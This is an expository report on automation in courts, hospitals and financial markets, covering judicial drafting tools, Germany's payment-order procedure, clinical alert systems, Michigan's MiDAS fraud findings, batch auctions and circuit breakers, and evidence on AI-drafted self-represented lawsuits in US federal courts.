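The local court in Frankfurt covers one of Europe's busiest airports and receives more than 10,000 claims from air passengers in a typical year. European law sets fixed compensation of up to €600 for long delays, so companies collect claims from passengers and file them in bulk. The court's software assistant, FRAUKE, extracts facts such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the pleadings. Once the judge has decided the outcome, FRAUKE proposes passages from earlier judgments that fit it.

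IBM developed both FRAUKE and OLGA, and the reported effects of tools of this kind come from IBM itself. Ferrari and colleagues repeat its statement that some systems can cut processing time by over 50%, but the figure has no comparison group. It is plausible for judgments that are nearly identical, but it doesn't measure how often the shorter process gets a case wrong.

Brazil's newer court tools write more freely than its earlier ones. ASSIS, in the state court of Rio de Janeiro, drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings, and MARIA drafts summaries of Supreme Court opinions for the justices to edit. A national resolution of March 2025 requires a person to review such text before it enters a ruling and forbids judges from asking a model what the result should be. The second rule is hard to enforce because asking for a draft decision usually means asking for a result too.

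Richard Re, a law professor whose work Arbel discusses, objects that writing an opinion is part of deciding the case. A judge who writes out the reasons sometimes discovers that they are unsound, and one who edits a fluent draft may never find out. Arbel replies that judges already rely on clerks and that there are many harmless steps between a spell-checker and a robot judge. His reply works for help with wording but is weaker for a court where each judge signs eight or nine rulings a day.

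*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, conducted in Pakistan. The researchers worked with the judiciary to build an assistant, also called JudgeGPT, that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes before it answers. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 received the tool and six 90-minute lessons in using it, 180 received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

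The specific lessons led judges to send far more prompts, an average of about 212 compared with about 25 for those who took the general course. The lessons also steered judges toward tasks such as improving and summarizing text, and away from open legal questions, where an invented answer is harder to spot.

Court records showed that districts with more trained judges closed more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the median district, where about 20% of judges had the tool and the lessons, closed an extra 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases did not rise. The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% for the control group. Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model 71% of the time,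 about as often as they agreed with each other.

The result on closed cases is encouraging but surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them must have closed almost a third more cases while sending the tool about five prompts a week. They may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, or those districts might have improved anyway. The researchers randomized judges, but the records count cases by district and cover only one year after the rollout. Higher courts will take years to show how many of the additional decisions were wrong.

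### Automatic decisions with a hearing on objection

Some researchers have asked whether software could do the judging itself. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as students had done in the same experiment, while the professional judges were influenced by sympathy. Sympathy is legally irrelevant here, so by that standard the model did better. A defender of the judges could answer that experience had taught them when a strict reading leads to a bad result, and a single invented case can't settle which view is right.

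Germany found a way to automate decisions decades ago without asking software to judge anything. Its payment order procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, works like this:

1. A creditor fills in a standard form at a central court, naming the debtor, the sum and the reason for the debt. The claim has to be for a fixed amount of money.
2. Software checks the form for gaps and formal faults. The court does not examine whether the debt exists, and the order has to tell the debtor so. The law says that the court should process automated applications by the next working day.
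3. The court has the order formally delivered to the debtor, who has two weeks to pay or object. An objection needs no reasons.
4. If the debtor objects, either side can have the case sent to an ordinary court. The creditor must then set out the claim properly, and a judge decides it.
5. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can request an enforcement order, which has the effect of a default judgment. The debtor gets two more weeks to object to that, and an objection again leads to a judge.

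German courts handle millions of applications for payment orders. An uncontested step takes about a day, and judges spend time only on disputes. The procedure can be this simple because it relies on the recipient to know things the court doesn't. Someone who has never bought anything from a company knows that better than a judge reading the file, and she can stop the order by returning a form.

The German automated debt procedure fails when someone who owes nothing stays silent. Suppose 1,000 creditors apply and 50 of the claims are wrong. If all 50 debtors object, the procedure makes no mistakes that a full examination would have caught. If only half object, 25 people end up with an enforceable debt they don't owe. The overall objection rate doesn't distinguish these cases, because people who do owe the money also object, sometimes to gain time. An institution that wants to copy the German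 model would need to know how often people with a good defense use it. It can't assume that they usually do in Los Angeles, where 94% of debt defendants don't respond at all.

The two systems also differ in how they protect debtors who don't respond. California requires debt buyers to produce documents even when nobody contests the claim, so the Default Assistant has documents to check. In Germany, a claim for a debt that is too old to sue on can go through, because German law leaves it to the debtor to raise the debt's age as a defense.

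### Hospitals that rebuilt the routine around an alert

Speed matters more in hospitals than in most courts. The best-known studies of hospital automation predate today's language models and examine systems that calculate a risk score from the medical record. How staff used the score mattered as much as the calculation.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2019. The software looked for patients outside intensive care who were likely to deteriorate within 12 hours. Its alerts went first to nurses in a remote office, who read the patient's record. If they thought the alert was warranted, they called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and spoke to the doctor. This spared the ward staff many false alarms.

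In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) used the alert system's gradual rollout to study its effect. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient set off an alert with 28,462 stays in which the patient's record would have set one off, but the hospital didn't have the system yet. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that patients in the first group were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert.

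The order in which hospitals joined wasn't randomized, and the comparison stays were earlier on average, so other improvements in care may account for part of the difference. The hospitals also gained remote nurses, trained response teams and fixed procedures along with the prediction software, so the study can't show what the software would have achieved alone.

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early antibiotics can save lives. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Roy Adams and colleagues, 2022) examined its use at five hospitals. Of about 590,000 patients, the study analyzed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within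 three hours, adjusted hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no one did, a relative reduction of about 19%.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study compares faster and slower responses and has no group without the system. Doctors may respond sooner when the case is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might do better anyway. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but medical records don't capture everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

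Newer trials have dealt with part of this problem by randomizing. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Surveillance System for Patient Deterioration*, tested a program called CONCERN on 74 hospital units, half of which received it. Nurses who check on a patient or write notes more often than the routine requires are probably worried, and CONCERN turns that behavior into a score the whole team can see. Over about 60,900 hospital stays, the risk of death was 36% lower in the units with the program. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which may mean that doctors acted on worries sooner. An effect on mortality this large needs to be repeated elsewhere, but the trial's design is much stronger than that of the earlier studies.

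Sepsis alerts may not need sophisticated prediction to reduce deaths. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, reports a trial in five Saudi hospitals that switched on alerts in 45 wards in random order. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. Among about 60,000 patients, adjusted hospital mortality within 90 days was 15% lower once the alerts were on. That is close to Kaiser's result, and it supports the view that much of the benefit comes from making someone check the patient.

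### Automation bias

Every option short of automatic decisions depends on a person catching the software's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without really checking it. It does the most damage when people give up a correct answer they would have reached alone. Worledge and colleagues looked for this by counting the cases in which students using the tool accepted a wrong recommendation on an item that students without it got right. They found a few such cases for each legal requirement. The students using the tool caught most of its errors, and they gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice.

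That is a good result for a tool that shows its evidence, tested on volunteers who had time to read it. A court under pressure might use the tool differently. If it saves staff a quarter of their time, managers can let them use that time for checking or give them more files. Staff who are short of time may favor whichever decision takes less work, as in the overloaded appeals courts, and with a drafting tool that means accepting the draft.

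Software also repeats its mistakes. When ten tired attorneys misread files, their errors differ, so a debt buyer can't count on any of them. But a program that misreads one company's standard contract can misread every case that company files, and a debt buyer with thousands of cases would have reason to find out which wording the program accepts. A sensible court would therefore have people review a random sample of files without seeing the program's recommendations, and continue these reviews even after the program has proved reliable.

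### Michigan's fraud findings

The strongest evidence against institutions automating their own side comes from MiDAS, a system that operated without human involvement. Michigan's unemployment agency began using it in October 2013 to compare claimants' statements with employers' reports. When the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using once the benefits ended. It issued a finding of fraud against anyone who didn't answer within ten days or whose answers it classified as an admission. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect it from wages and tax refunds.

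Some mismatches came from the software's own arithmetic. Employers report wages by quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits in the second half. MiDAS could record her as earning $500 every week, so she would appear to have been working while she claimed benefits.

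People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only when the state took their money. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the victims could seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Supporters of automation reply that the problem was the lack of human review. The software was good at finding mismatches, which are a reasonable basis for choosing files to examine. An official could have resolved most of them by phoning the claimant or the employer. In their view, Michigan should have used MiDAS for triage, as Kaiser used its alerts, and had someone like the remote nurse review each score before the state acted on it.

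Michigan's own figures support only part of that reply. Staff had taken some part in the fraud findings in roughly 31,000 other cases, and the agency later decided that about 44% of those findings were wrong too. Errors were far less common when staff were involved, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. But automation bias is most likely when an official sees a file already marked as fraud and has many more waiting.

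The German payment order also issues decisions that nobody has examined, and its safeguards are mostly outside the software. The debtor gets formal notice and can object on a form without giving reasons, and the creditor must then prove the claim to a judge. The order adds costs and interest but doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. Michigan's claimants had to prove their innocence to the agency that would keep the penalty, sometimes over payments from years before. A state that wants to automate such findings could borrow the German rule and let any objection made before it collects the money cancel the finding until an official has made the case from scratch. The state would lose some of the speed it paid for, and it would lose the most where the software was most often wrong.

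## The case for changing rules so that speed brings no advantage

When an institution automates, its counterparties can respond by buying faster software, and the institution may have to upgrade again. Changing the rules so that speed brings no advantage aims to end this race. Stock exchanges are the best place to study such changes, because traders there have competed at machine speed for about two decades and exchanges record events to the millionth of a second. Researchers can therefore measure what speed is worth and what happens when the rules change.

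### How continuous trading rewards speed

Most stock exchanges trade continuously. The exchange's computer keeps an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy or sell a share at stated prices. Someone who wants to buy at once takes the cheapest offer to sell, and if two sellers ask the same price, the one whose offer arrived first sells first. The computer handles messages, including cancellations, one at a time in the order they arrive.

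Many of the standing offers come from dealers, who post one price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell. They earn the difference, called the spread. Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and a dealer offers to buy at $9.98 and sell at $10.02. News then makes the share worth $10.05. (The news is often a price change somewhere else, such as a jump in a Chicago futures contract that follows the whole market.) The dealer tries to cancel the offer to sell at $10.02, but nine other fast firms have seen the same news, and each sends an order to buy at that price. The exchange processes the ten messages one at a time, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation comes first only one time in ten. The other nine times, another firm pays $10.02 for a share worth $10.05, and the dealer loses three cents.

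Economists call this latency arbitrage. The winner doesn't know anything that the losers don't. A firm that buys faster equipment wins more often until the others buy it too, and then the odds return to what they were but everyone has higher costs. The economist Eric Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, gives the example of Spread Networks, which in 2010 invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, and was soon obsolete.

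Ordinary customers pay for the race. In the example, the dealer loses an average of 2.7 cents each time the price jumps, and gives up the 0.3 cents it could expect to make by joining the race against another dealer's offer instead. Posting offers is therefore worthwhile only if customers bring in at least three cents per jump. Each customer pays two cents, the gap between the share's value and the dealer's price, so the dealer needs three customers for every two jumps. If only one customer comes per jump, the dealer has to set its prices 2.5 cents from the share's value, so that what the customer pays covers the 2.5 cents a jump then costs the dealer.

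### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the market. An exchange computer that treats time as continuous and processes messages one by one will always produce a winner, even when everybody reacts at the same moment. They propose that exchanges instead hold auctions at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange collects all the orders and cancellations that arrive during the interval, then finds the single price at which supply meets demand, and all trades take place at that price. An order that arrives early in the interval has no priority over one that arrives late.

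Suppose the dealer from the example is one millisecond slower than the nine other firms, which would be too slow to compete in a continuous market. If the news comes halfway through a 100-millisecond interval, the dealer's cancellation still removes the offer at $10.02 well before the computer matches the orders. The slower connection matters only if the news comes in a window of about one millisecond near the end of the interval, or 1% of the time.

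Even then, the nine firms can't get the share by being first. Each would like to pay $10.02, but any of them can outbid the rest by offering $10.03, and the bidding should push the price close to $10.05. The dealer then sells the share for roughly what it is worth.

Batch auctions also have drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) notes that traders have to wait and cannot be sure their orders will go through. If there are more buyers than sellers at the final price, the exchange has to ration the shares by some other rule, such as a lottery or allocation in proportion to order size. The interval between auctions is also a compromise. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), prices go stale if it is too long, and some sniping continues if it is too short.

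### What the races in London cost

For years nobody could measure how much latency arbitrage there was, because ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British companies during nine weeks in the autumn of 2015, including failed attempts to buy and cancellations that came too late. They identified a race whenever several firms tried to take or withdraw the same offer at almost the same moment and some of them failed.

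There were 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for the average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms. Most often the winner beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange put it first. Races overall made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

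The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money for the winner. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.005% of the value traded, so an investor buying £10,000 of shares would pay about 50 pence. But they estimate that the same rate across the world's stock markets comes to about $5 billion a year, and that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

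The 17% is a calculation of what would happen if dealers no longer lost money to snipers, their other costs stayed the same, and competition passed the savings on to investors. The data are also eleven years old, although *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) still uses the London figures as the benchmark for traditional markets. Aquilina and colleagues also write that the move from trading floors to computers clearly reduced the cost of trading, so the losses to snipers don't mean that electronic trading has been bad for investors overall.

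Exchanges haven't adopted batch auctions, despite the large potential savings for investors. Budish attributes this to the more than $1 billion a year that American stock exchanges earn by selling fast connections and data, which would be worth much less in a batch auction. In his model with Robin Lee and John Shim, the first exchange to switch would win customers, but its rivals could copy it, and competition would then eliminate the profits along with the income from selling speed. The exchanges are therefore better off if none of them switches. Investors who lose 50 pence at a time also have little reason to campaign for a change, while the few firms that win most of the races have a strong reason to oppose one.

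### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, a deliberate delay that traders call a speed bump. The best known is at IEX, where messages spend 350 microseconds in a coil of cable. A delay that applies equally to everyone doesn't change who wins, since the dealer's cancellation and the nine orders to buy leave the coil in the same sequence they entered it. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, explain that IEX makes an exception for offers whose prices traders have asked it to tie to prices in the wider market. IEX's computer updates those offers without delay, so when the price moves elsewhere, it can correct an offer while a sniper's order is still in the coil.

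A laboratory experiment that Aramian and Comerton-Forde review supports this reading. Participants spent 20% less on fast technology when dealers could cancel without delay, but a delay for everybody did not change their spending.

Unequal delays can also protect fast dealers at the expense of ordinary investors. In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began holding most incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds, but exempted standing offers above a minimum size. Suppose a pension fund wants 10,000 shares and sends orders to several exchanges at once. The other exchanges fill their part immediately. Fast dealers on Alpha can see those trades and withdraw their offers before the fund's delayed order gets through, even though the fund wasn't sniping them.

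Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that Alpha's delay raised the profits of fast dealers there at the expense of other dealers and the market as a whole. But a study by the Canadian regulator IIROC and the Bank of Canada found no evidence of harm across the market, according to Markets Media's *IIROC*. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The French market regulator found that after the derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying some orders in 2019, trading in French stock options became cheaper both on Eurex and on a rival exchange without the delay.

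Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that speed bumps usually improve trading on the exchange that has them, but that the effect on the whole market is still unclear. IEX handled only about 2% of American trading when they wrote.

Firms that profit from speed have fought these delays in court. In September 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX Options, a new exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay and software that can cancel or reprice a dealer's outdated offers. Global Trading's *IEX* (2025) reported that Citadel Securities, one of the largest dealers, asked a court to overturn the approval. Citadel had lost a similar case about IEX's stock exchange in 2022, and it lost again in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026), Judge Robin Rosenbaum rejected the argument that the new exchange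 addresses a problem that doesn't exist. The judges decided that the SEC had enough evidence to act, which is a lower standard than proof that the delay will help investors. In October 2026 OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options, announced that it would serve the new exchange.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change on March 23, 2020, when it switched from batch auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Until then it was the only large exchange that relied mainly on batch auctions. Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) gives efficiency and transparency as the reasons. If Budish and colleagues are right, sniping should have increased and trading should have become more expensive.

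*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar ones in South Korea, which didn't change its rules. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (Citadel Securities, 2022) used Hong Kong as the comparison and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
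| Period | Three months before and three after, leaving out February to April 2020 | One year before and one year after |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down slightly |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down about 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled over the five best prices |

The switch happened just as the pandemic reached financial markets, so the results depend heavily on the period and comparison chosen. Citadel Securities' own figures show that volatility in Taiwan fell by only about 5.5%. The rest of the 18% comes from assuming that volatility would otherwise have risen as it did in Hong Kong. The firm also had no direct measure of the spread, so it used an estimate based on short-term price movements, and it has a financial interest in the result because it earns its money from continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues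 matched companies one by one and left out the worst months of the crisis, which makes their result more convincing, although it is still based on a single event.

Their results support the theory about sniping. Dealers lost 36% more from prices moving against them just after a trade. But their other costs and profits fell by 11%, perhaps because they no longer had to wait for the next auction to sell unwanted shares. For shares that traded less often, the two effects cancelled out and trading cost the same as before. This is a reason to doubt that investors in London would save the full 17%.

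Taiwan also shows that longer intervals aren't always better. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved when the exchange shortened the interval in steps from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014. Even five seconds is 50 times the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest, so neither change in Taiwan tested their proposal.

In Europe, traders can choose between batch auctions and continuous trading. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* reports that the European market regulator found that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while batch auctions and some other ways of trading grew. This suggests that some traders think batch auctions are worth the wait, but they may prefer them for reasons unrelated to speed, such as revealing less about their orders.

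### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading for long enough that people can step in, whereas a batch auction lasts a fraction of a second and leaves the decisions to software. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two thresholds don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. During the pause, a firm can check whether its software has malfunctioned, and investors can find out whether any news justifies the fall.

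Even a pause too short for people to think things through may help. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, automated selling drove down the main S&P 500 futures contract within minutes, until the Chicago exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied and began to recover when trading resumed. Many individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling.

The objection is that a circuit breaker can hasten the selling it is supposed to stop. Suppose the market is down 6.5% and an investor needs to raise cash today. If she waits, trading may stop before she can sell. So she sells now, and her order pushes the market closer to the 7% fall that halts trading. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and find that a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and the market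 more likely to reach it.

China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 4, the first day under the rules, the market hit both limits. On January 7 it hit both again in less than half an hour, including the pause. Investors who returned from the first halt knew that another fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling for the rest of the day. The regulator suspended the rules that evening.

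American markets behaved differently in March 2020. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in eight trading days, but the market never fell as far as the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. But the wider gap between the 7% and 13% limits is a plausible reason for the difference from China, because investors returning from a halt had less reason to rush.

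Batch auctions might also make crashes rarer and less severe. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) wrote that the auctions should make small flash crashes less likely, because dealers who don't fear sniping will offer more shares. The economist Ravi Jagannathan found that auctions one minute apart would make crashes significantly less severe. However, he assumed the sequence of orders would stay the same, and traders who knew about the auctions would probably have sent different orders.

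### What courts, hospitals and universities can borrow

Exchanges have advantages that other institutions lack. One share in a company is as good as another, so a computer can match any buyer with any seller, but each dismissal claim or patient has its own facts. Researchers in London could value a race by looking at the market price a moment later, but a tribunal has no figure that shows right after a decision whether it was correct. An exchange can also change the rules for everyone who trades there, if its regulator approves. An American hospital deals with many insurers, each with its own procedures, and a court can't rewrite the laws that give people the right to sue.

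Fixed windows for collecting requests are useful wherever an institution serves whoever comes first. Suppose a clinic releases 20 appointments at eight in the morning and 200 people want one, 50 of whom have software that books within a second. Those 50 people will take all 20 appointments. If the clinic instead collects requests until noon and draws lots, they will get about five, in line with their numbers. The clinic could also give the appointments to the patients who need them most, which it can't do if it books patients in the order they apply.

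But the window removes only the advantage of speed. If each of the 50 has software that sends ten requests under different names, they will have 500 of the 650 entries in the lottery and win about 15 of the 20 appointments. The clinic also has to make sure that each person sends only one request.

Most court deadlines, like the 21 days for Australian dismissal claims, already give people a set period in which to file, so tribunals have little speed advantage to remove. Batching also does very little to help tribunals handle the volume of claims. An exchange's computer clears a batch almost instantly, but a tribunal that collects 1,000 claims over a month still has to decide all 1,000.

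Considering cases together helps most when they compete for something scarce, such as research money or places on a course, because the institution can compare all the candidates before it chooses. A court can save work by hearing similar claims together, but it shouldn't rank them against each other, because an unfairly dismissed worker's right to compensation doesn't depend on what other claims arrived that week.

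Pauses carry over better, especially as a check on an institution's own software. Suppose an agency's system usually produces 50 fraud findings a week and suddenly produces 1,000. A circuit breaker could hold all of them until officials have examined a sample, without harming honest claimants. Such a breaker might have limited the damage in Michigan. But it works only if the agency knows how many findings are normal in a week, so a system that had been wrong from its first day might never trigger it.

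Pausing incoming cases is more dangerous, because people can lose their rights if a deadline passes during the pause. A tribunal that stopped accepting claims for two weeks would have to extend everyone's deadline by two weeks. A monthly limit could create its own magnet effect. If a tribunal accepted only the first 500 claims each month, people would rush to file on the first day, and those with software would file before everyone else.

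To deal with volume, an institution needs rules that remove either the benefit of sending more or the need to send anything. Submission quotas at research conferences are an example of the first. An insurer does the second when it stops requiring approval for treatments ordered by reliable doctors. Financial exchanges offer little evidence on either kind of rule, but the companies best placed to end the speed race there were earning money from it, which suggests that others may have to make the change. An insurer that saves money whenever a hospital is too busy to challenge a refusal has a similar reason to keep its procedure unchanged.

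The London study also suggests that institutions should record attempts that fail, since researchers could see the races only after they obtained the failed messages. Similarly, a count of decided cases leaves out claimants who gave up halfway through a form and refusals that no one at the hospital had time to contest. To learn whether a new rule has helped slower people, an institution will need to count both before and after the change.

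## Are AI tools behind the rise in lawsuits without lawyers in US federal courts?

Proposals to protect, automate or redesign a court are often based on the belief that AI has brought it more cases. US federal court records can be used to test that belief because they show the subject of every civil case and whether each side has a lawyer. People who sue in federal court without a lawyer also have to draft their own complaint, which is the kind of work a chatbot makes easier.

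*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases going back to fiscal 2005, excluding prisoner petitions and mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one product. (The federal fiscal year ends on September 30.) The share of cases with a self-represented litigant stayed near 11% for almost two decades. It was 11.6% in 2022, 11.4% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year through 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

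Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the growth. They brought 39,167 cases without a lawyer in 2025, compared with an average of 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In all but six states, self-represented litigants filed more cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Shah and Levy then split 86 types of case into two halves by how often people had handled them without a lawyer before ChatGPT. The "simple" half includes civil rights, where 51% of cases had a self-represented litigant, as well as foreclosure and employment discrimination. The "complex" half includes patents, at 3%, and product liability. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple types and barely moved in the complex ones. Shah and Levy take this as a sign that AI helps most where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. But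 the simple types are by definition those where many people were already close to going without a lawyer, so anything that made lawyers harder to afford would probably have raised the self-represented share in the same types.

Vermont shows how tangled the causes can be. Its federal court used to get about 45 self-represented cases a year, and in fiscal 2024 it got 1,121. Nearly all of the additional plaintiffs were immigrants asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their delayed applications. They shared instructions online, and one applicant described drafting his papers with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. AI made these suits cheap, but the applicants also had a long delay to complain about and a small court known for working fast. (Vermont alone doesn't explain the national trend. Leaving it out lowers the national share by less than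 half a percentage point.)

### More activity, same speed

Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, the individual motions, responses and orders that a court records. They had complete entries for 54 of the 94 district courts, and those 54 handle about 80% of self-represented cases. The average number of entries in a self-represented case's first 180 days rose by 38%, from 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Total entries per court from these cases rose by 158%, so the number of cases per court must have grown by about 87% (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58).

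Docket entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers over the same period, from 18.2 to 22.5, so self-represented people aren't the only source of the extra work. Among self-represented cases, the simple types went from 16.4 entries to 24.3, while the complex types hardly changed. These numbers are only a rough guide to how much of a judge's time the cases take, because a docket entry can be a 40-page motion or a one-line scheduling notice.

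Measuring whether cases take longer is harder, because many recent ones haven't finished. Suppose half of all cases last three months and half last 15. Finished cases filed in 2019 will average nine months. But in December 2025, only the three-month cases filed that summer will have finished, so someone comparing the two averages may conclude that courts have become three times as fast.

Shah and Levy avoid this error by giving every case the same amount of time. They keep only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ends, then calculate the share that ended within 180 days, counting unfinished cases in the total. That share was about the same for recent self-represented cases as for those from 2015 to 2019. The result was similar with limits of 90 days or a year.

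Courts therefore seem to have kept up so far, at least with cases that end quickly. But judges can keep up by giving each filing less attention, as the overloaded appeals courts may have done, and the docket data can't show whether that has happened. Cases that take several years could also slow down without affecting the 180-day figure.

Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%. Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that because wins are still so rare, it is unclear whether people are getting more access to justice.

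### Looking for AI in the complaints

These numbers are not direct evidence that anyone used AI. Shah and Levy therefore ran a random sample of 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, 1,600 in all, through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 2 of the 200 from 2023, 7 from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36 (18%) from early 2026.

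The best-known critique of the study, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), calls AI detection a suspect research method. Outsiders can't inspect how Pangram works, and the one accuracy test that Shah and Levy cite didn't include legal documents. Other research has found that detectors too often flag writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. They also miss a lot of AI-generated text. In one study, paraphrasing such text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

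Pangram seems to raise few false alarms on legal writing. It flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. At that rate, about one of the 66 later hits would be a false alarm. Paraphrasing would make the true share of AI-written complaints higher than 18%. The objection about non-native speakers is harder to dismiss, because the complaints came from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers. Self-represented litigants are underrepresented in it, so the older complaints are a weak test of how Pangram treats their writing.

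The archive causes a bigger problem for explaining why self-representation has grown. The sample of 1,600 complaints includes some by lawyers, though Georgetown Law describes them all as self-represented filings. Shah and Levy don't report separate results for the two groups, so in principle lawyers could have written most of the flagged complaints.

A newer estimate covers state courts, where most American lawsuits take place. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. The researchers had to calibrate their detectors for the task because general ones perform poorly on legal vocabulary and boilerplate.

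Even a perfect detector of AI-written complaints would not show whether AI tools caused the rise in lawsuits without lawyers. Someone who was going to sue anyway may use a chatbot to save time writing the complaint.

### How complaints that look AI-written fare

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares lawsuits that seem to involve AI with those that don't. It uses about 2.8 million federal filings and finds the same rise as Shah and Levy. Before ChatGPT launched, the share of cases brought by plaintiffs without lawyers was growing by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterwards it grew by about three percentage points a year, with no jump at the launch. The share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

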